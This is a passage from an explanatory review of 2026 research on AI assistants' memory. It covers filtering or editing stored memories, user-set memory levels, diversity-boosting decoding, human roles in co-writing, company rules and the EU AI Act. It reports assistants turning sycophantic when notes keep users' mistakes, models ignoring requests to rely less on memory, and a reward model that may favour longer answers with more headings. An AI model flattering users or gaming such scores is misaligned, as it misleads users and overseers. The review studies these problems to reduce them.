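Measures that change an assistant's memory often require no effort from the user, because the software can apply them before the model answers. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that the simplest measure, leaving the memories out, strongly reduced sycophancy but made answers much less accurate. A filter that let through only selected memories preserved considerably more accuracy. It also reduced sycophancy about objective facts in every model tested, and the reduction was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of a model and an AI judge. How filtering compared with rewriting every memory depended on the model and the judge.

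Developers can also change what the assistant saves. Bensal and colleagues traced much of the sycophancy in their tests to notes that kept users' mistakes but lost the corrections. Three small changes they made to a memory system reduced sycophancy substantially, and it still recalled facts at least as well as existing systems. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents whose notes carried a user's mistaken view into later sessions. Editing the note, or firmly instructing the agent not to save it, brought failures back down to the level of a single session.

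Correcting a memory works, but Ruth can edit the note about managing people only if she knows it exists and suspects that it matters. An assistant could help by showing which stored items it used for an answer. If she saw "does not want to manage people" beside her list of options, she would probably notice the problem at once.

A third approach is to sort memories by area of life and show the model only the relevant group. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested ways of structuring memories with seven models. Compared with giving the model everything, restructuring reduced the use of memories from unrelated areas by an average of 8% and kept the useful personalization. This is a modest gain. Sorting memories this way would not help Ruth here, because her remark about managing people and the Denver offer are both about work.

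Simply telling a model to be selective about using personal context does little. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, one version of the instructions told models to use it only when it would meaningfully improve the answer. Users preferred the answer with memory in 43.3% of comparisons and the one without in 40.6%. This is barely an advantage for memory, though it is a better result than with ordinary instructions.

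The same study used people's judgments to build a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to write higher-scoring ones. The model correctly predicted which of two answers a new user clearly preferred 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary AI judge. There may be little room for improvement, because people who had strongly preferred one answer chose it again three days later only 73.9% of the time. But headings and length predicted people's choices best, so an assistant trained on these scores might just learn to write longer answers with more headings. The researchers have not yet trained an assistant this way.

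### Letting users set the level of memory

Sometimes only the user knows how much an assistant should rely on past work. Ruth might want hers to follow her earlier letters closely when it drafts a reply to Denver, but to ignore them when she is looking for new ideas. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this reliance as a setting with five levels, from 1 for a fresh start to 5 for close reliance on past work.

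Current models do not follow such a setting well. When the researchers told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rely on memory as little as possible, most answers still scored 4 or 5. The researchers therefore trained two small models to adjust their reliance on memory to what the user wanted. They measured the error as

*δ* = |*D* − *p*|

where *p* is the level the user wanted and *D* is the level that an AI judge gave the answer. For the larger of the two models, training reduced the average error from 1.57 to 1.13, and the quality of the answers stayed about the same.

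An average error of 1.13 is still large on a five-level scale. If each level was equally common in the test, a model that ignored the user and always answered at level 3 would have had an average error of 1.2. The trained model did move toward the requested level, but not reliably enough for users to count on it. Huang and colleagues also used invented research and tutoring projects. They measured how far answers relied on memory, but not whether the answers became less sycophantic or offered a wider range of options.

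The best-supported measure against a narrowing range of ideas is a session without memory. Hu and colleagues found that answers to related questions were more varied when memory was off. This fits the results of MemBubble, in which rewording the question or asking for something novel did not close the gap in variety between answers with and without memory. Several assistants already let users start a chat that ignores their stored history.

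But a session without memory also lacks facts that Ruth needs. The assistant knows about the inspection job only from her mail, so without it the assistant could not list that job, though it might usefully suggest that she ask her employer about other roles. Her best option is probably to ask once with memory and once without, then compare the lists. The extra minute is reasonable for a decision about where to live but excessive for a dinner recipe.

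### Keeping people's work different

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, try to make AI writing less typical by changing how the model chooses words. Their Semantic Repulsion Technique first generates 12 answers to the user's request and works out what they have in common. It shows the answers on a map, with the most typical region in yellow, and the user moves a slider to set how far the new text should be from that region. While writing, the software gives each possible next word the score

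*s* − *λw*

where *s* is the main model's score for the word, *w* is a weaker model's score and *λ* is the slider setting. Words that the weaker model also favors lose the most, which makes obvious choices less likely. The software also penalizes phrases that recur across the 12 answers, and rules out words that the main model considers very unlikely. Without controls of this kind, the text turned into nonsense.

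Across 1,500 generated texts, the technique increased semantic diversity by 85 to 167% and reduced stock phrases by 43 to 95%, depending on the type of task. Beyond a certain setting, the texts became less relevant to the request without becoming more original. In a user study, 11 of 16 participants said they would use the strong version for several tasks, compared with 3 of 16 for ordinary output. Participants also found the strong version's texts more useful and coherent. These results are promising, but the study was too small to be more than weak evidence.

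Khan and Wester say that their technique produces divergence, not creativity. It moves a text away from what the model usually writes, so it could make Ruth's letter to Denver more unusual without bringing it any closer to what she thinks.

Another way to get variety is to have a person do part of the work. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested which part that should be. They split story writing into six stages: planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. At each stage, a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo continued from the previous stage's output. The study covered 427 stories and 333 human writers.

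The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to others in its group written from the same prompt. Stories written entirely by people averaged 0.53, and stories written entirely by AI averaged 0.19. In four other groups, people took one role and AI did the rest.

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planned the story | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
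| Reviewed the drafts | 0.21 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |

People's first drafts were about as varied as drafts the AI wrote from people's plans. But later AI revisions removed more variety from the people's drafts, perhaps because the AI kept a plan's main elements when it changed the wording. The variety people added by revising lasted because no AI edited the text after their final revision.

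Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it added variety and raters found the resulting stories about as creative as those written by AI alone. Stories that people revised scored lowest of the four groups for creativity, at 4.54 out of 7, but the differences among the groups could have been due to chance. The evidence that planning and revising both add variety is therefore much stronger than the evidence that planning is better than revising. The study also used an old model, and each group had only about two dozen chains of stories, all based on the same four prompts.

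The result for reviewers matters most for personal assistants, because assistants increasingly give users a finished draft to comment on or approve. Reviewing added almost no variety, and people enjoyed it less than writing. If the result carries over to letters, Ruth would do better to write three lines about why she wants the job and let the assistant build on them, or to rewrite its draft herself. Writing the three lines would also commit her to her own reasons before she sees the assistant's, which could help her judgment as well as the variety of what she writes.

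*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* makes similar proposals based on theory. It suggests that tools should ask users to state their goals first, prompt them to explore alternatives before accepting a draft, and show them how typical their text is. The paper does not test these ideas, though Khan and Wester's map is a working version of the last one.

### What companies and the law require

Some developers have published rules on dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users. Since October 2025, it has also told them to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging emotional reliance.

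Anthropic's standard is sensible, and it fits the distinction between deferring for one's own reasons and deferring out of habit. But it is hard to apply, because Ruth has never told her assistant which skills she would mind losing, so it has to either guess what she would endorse or ask her. These documents also describe how companies want their models to behave, and they are not evidence that the models behave that way.

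Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when it recommends decisions to people. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

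These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which excludes most of what a personal assistant does. It would cover a European employer's software for ranking job applicants, but generally not an assistant that helps an applicant decide whether to take the job. On automation bias, it requires only that people be able to stay aware of it, not that designers show they have reduced it. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings about AI persuasion have had mixed results.

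### The problem of friction

Many of these measures require time or effort from users, while companies judge their products largely by how much people like and use them. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants preferred the less effective questions, and Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked taking away their own judgment. A company that tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the higher-rated one could easily discard the version that is better for users.

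A company may also lose customers if it adds friction and its competitors don't. The companies behind Muse, dots and Duet all promise to take work off people's hands. If Ruth had to answer a question before each suggestion, her assistant would be giving her extra work several times a day, and she would probably turn the feature off within a week.

But users sometimes prefer the design that serves them better. Most of Khan and Wester's participants wanted the less typical texts, and people who could compare answers with and without memory often chose the one without. Users don't have to do anything for an assistant to filter its memories or take better notes, so companies have little excuse for not trying those measures first. The ones that reduce sycophancy have some of the most encouraging results.

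Buçinca and colleagues suggest using measures that do need effort only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. An assistant may struggle to recognize those cases, since a question about a lease may look routine when it is really about leaving a sick parent. Users could mark them in advance. Ruth might tell her assistant to ask for her view first on anything that affects where she lives, whom she works for or how her father is cared for, and to handle everything else without asking. She may tolerate a delay that she has chosen, and she could lift the rule whenever she wanted. Researchers could test this by giving some users such a setting and checking a few months later how many still had it on.
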